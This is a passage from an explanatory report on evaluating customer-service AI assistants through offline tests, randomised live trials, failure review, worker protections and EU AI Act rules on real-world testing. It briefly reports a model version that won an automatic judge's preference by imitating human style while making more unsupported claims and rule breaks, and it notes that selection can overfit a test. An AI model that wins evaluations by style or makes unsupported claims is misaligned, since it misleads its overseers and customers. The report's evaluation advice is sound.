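T-Tech's sequence resembles the invented plan, although its AI agent answers customers directly. The team first compared versions of the agent on 500 stored conversations that the company's old bot had passed to people. It then chose a version through a nine-day trial with 19,118 randomly assigned customers. Next, it tested that version against the old bot for eight days and monitored it for about five weeks. In the second trial, the share of conversations closed without a human worker rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

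The first trial prevented the mistake of choosing a version of the assistant on style alone. One version had learned to imitate the style of human workers' answers, and an automatic judge preferred it in 74.2% of the comparisons that had a winner. In live use, it closed only 78.6% of conversations without a human worker, while the version with the less human style closed 84.4%. The offline tests had given some warning, since the judge flagged 23.5% of the first version's answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, compared with 8.6% for the other version.

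Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a similar process at Keeta, the food delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace the GPT-5.4 model behind its customer service AI agent with a smaller one of its own. Each new version first handles 559 simulated cases. The simulated customer is given only the information a real one would have seen so far, and a refund counts only if the simulated system carried it out, whatever the AI agent claims. A separate check then looks for mistakes in the conversations. If a version's combined score is at least as good as its predecessor's, it serves part of the real traffic while GPT-5.4 serves the rest. A person has to approve each release, and the previous version remains available as a fallback.

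| Version | Period in 2026 | Combined offline score | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The offline score rose with every version, and live satisfaction improved in four of the five steps. In the first step, live satisfaction got worse even though the offline score had its largest rise. The largest live improvement, from V3 to V4, came with the smallest offline one. Few customers gave ratings and the mix of requests changed between periods, so chance may explain some of these changes. The advantages of V4 and V5 over GPT-5.4 are not statistically significant. Keeta's offline test was useful for tracking progress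 over several versions, but small gains in its score poorly predicted how customers would respond to the next version.

### Turning live failures into test cases

Both companies use failures in live use to improve their systems. At T-Tech, professional reviewers read 674 of the AI agent's answers and found recurring mistakes, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The team turned these mistakes into 14 yes-or-no checks and used 10 of them in training. Keeta first works out whether the model, the written policy or a software tool caused a failure, because retraining a model won't fix an outdated policy.

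The invented centre could do the same whenever a reviewer finds a bad message. It would save the chat as it stood when the assistant wrote the draft, without anything the customer revealed later, and have an experienced worker write down what an acceptable reply must contain. It should also record whether the worker who sent the message had edited the draft. If the draft was right and that worker introduced the error, the case is not evidence about the model and should be used in staff training instead.

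Adding past failures to the offline set makes it less like ordinary work. Suppose the assistant gets 450 of 500 random chats right, and the centre adds 100 failures of a kind that occurs in 1% of live chats. The score drops from 90% to 75%, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the next version fixes every failure of this kind, it will get the 100 added cases and about five more of the random chats right. This will raise the offline score by 17.5 points, to 92.5%, but accuracy on live chats by only about one point. The centre should therefore report the two sets separately, using the added failures to check whether a known fault has returned and the random chats to measure how the assistant does on ordinary work.

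Developers can also gradually fit an assistant to the test by choosing whichever version scores best on it. Keeta therefore keeps the failures it learns from separate from its test cases. T-Tech saved a second sample of 500 conversations from two weeks later and used it only to test the final versions. The judge flagged 7.1% of the chosen version's answers in that sample, compared with 8.6% in the original sample, so the good result wasn't limited to the cases used for selection.

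The centre also needs to check that the offline score still predicts what happens to customers, because fresh cases alone don't show this. Each time it releases a version to a random group of workers, it can record the change in the offline score and the change in repeat contacts. If changes in the score no longer predict changes in repeat contacts, it needs new measures or new cases. It also needs a new baseline when its policies change. Keeta rebuilds its simulated cases from the latest policy, and Jiang and colleagues warn that scores from tests built on different policies are not a controlled comparison.

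### Protecting workers and customers

Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so the centre should let workers decline the pilot or leave it without giving a reason, and have someone other than their line manager handle this. It should also lower their chat targets during the pilot. Otherwise workers who check drafts carefully will fall behind and have an incentive to check less.

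Workers also need to be able to report problems without being scored on their reports. If a manager treats ignored drafts as resistance, workers will send drafts they don't trust, and the adoption figures will become useless. The centre could give individual logs only to the evaluation team and show managers totals for the whole pilot. Harmful messages need an exception, since a worker who sends one still has to help put it right.

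Customers should know that the centre is testing an AI assistant and how to complain about it. They already deal with a human worker, so the fallback is for that worker to carry on without the assistant's drafts. To make this possible, the centre should keep its standard replies up to date and occasionally turn the assistant off to check that workers can manage without it. If a draft led to a wrong refusal, reviewers should search for other customers who received the same advice, because some won't complain.

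Researchers can report clinical pilots using DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for small, early studies in which an AI system supports clinicians' decisions about real patients. Under the guideline, they should describe the patients and clinicians, how the clinicians learned to use the system, and where it fitted into their work. They should also report how often clinicians followed the advice, why they departed from it, what errors occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. *AI as an intervention* notes that, under the guideline, design and evaluation choices should be reported in the context of the clinical use. DECIDE-AI doesn't set a standard that the system must meet, so a study can follow the guideline completely and still find that the system is unsafe.

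### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The European Union's AI Act has rules for live tests of "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use (Annex III) or by the product they belong to (Annex I). WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) lists worker management among the uses in Annex III. An assistant that only drafts replies to shoppers is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the centre used it to evaluate workers, which is another reason to keep its logs out of performance reviews.

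Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such tests of high-risk systems under certain conditions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the provider must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The provider must also register the test. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months, and can be extended once for another six months.

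Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024) requires people to give informed consent before they take part, after learning the test's aims, conditions and expected duration, and any inconvenience it may cause them. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, so an organisation testing a high-risk assistant should get legal advice on whether its customers count as subjects as well as its workers. It should also ask whether the consent rule covers people in a silent trial, because the definition of real-world testing doesn't depend on whether staff see the output.

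*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 27 July 2026. Article 60, which used to cover only the uses in Annex III, now also covers products in Section A of Annex I. These include medical devices, although the testing rules in medical device law still apply. A new Article 60a lets member states permit tests of AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, under national frameworks.

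| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The extended rules on real-world testing |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for testing AI under official supervision |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
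| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk products in Annex I |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the first of these dates. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty clearly matters for an AI agent that talks to customers. It is less likely to apply to a draft that a worker reads and sends, but the centre loses little by telling customers anyway.

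### The case against long pilots

The invented plan takes 12 weeks, and in about the same time Keeta put six versions of its model into service. By the end of a six-month pilot, the supplier may have withdrawn the model that the centre tested. Delay also postpones any benefit from the assistant. If it saves 30 seconds per chat, the centre loses about 33 hours of staff time for each day of delay. In a clinic, delay could let through errors that the assistant would have caught. *AI as an intervention* supports randomised trials of medical AI but acknowledges that they are expensive, and that even trials designed to adapt as results come in may not keep up with the technology.

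This is a good argument against keeping a small pilot running for months, because the same 30 workers add little information about rare failures after the first week or two. It is a weaker argument against live testing, which can be quick where there are many cases. T-Tech's two randomised trials, for example, took 17 days in total. Clinics have fewer patients and slower outcomes, so they can't always run trials as quickly.

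Some of what the centre has learned still applies to a new model, because the delay before a draft appears, the policies that limit what workers may offer and the way customers share a queue mostly stay the same. For a routine update, the centre could rerun the offline tests, run a silent trial for a few days and then give the new version to a random tenth of its workers while the others keep the old one. It would need another full pilot if the assistant took on a new role, such as sending replies without a worker's approval.

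Some effects, such as seasonal problems and loss of skill, take months to appear. The centre can launch the assistant before measuring them, as long as it can still turn the assistant off. But it should measure them before taking steps that are hard to reverse, such as cutting jobs or dropping the training that lets workers manage without drafts.
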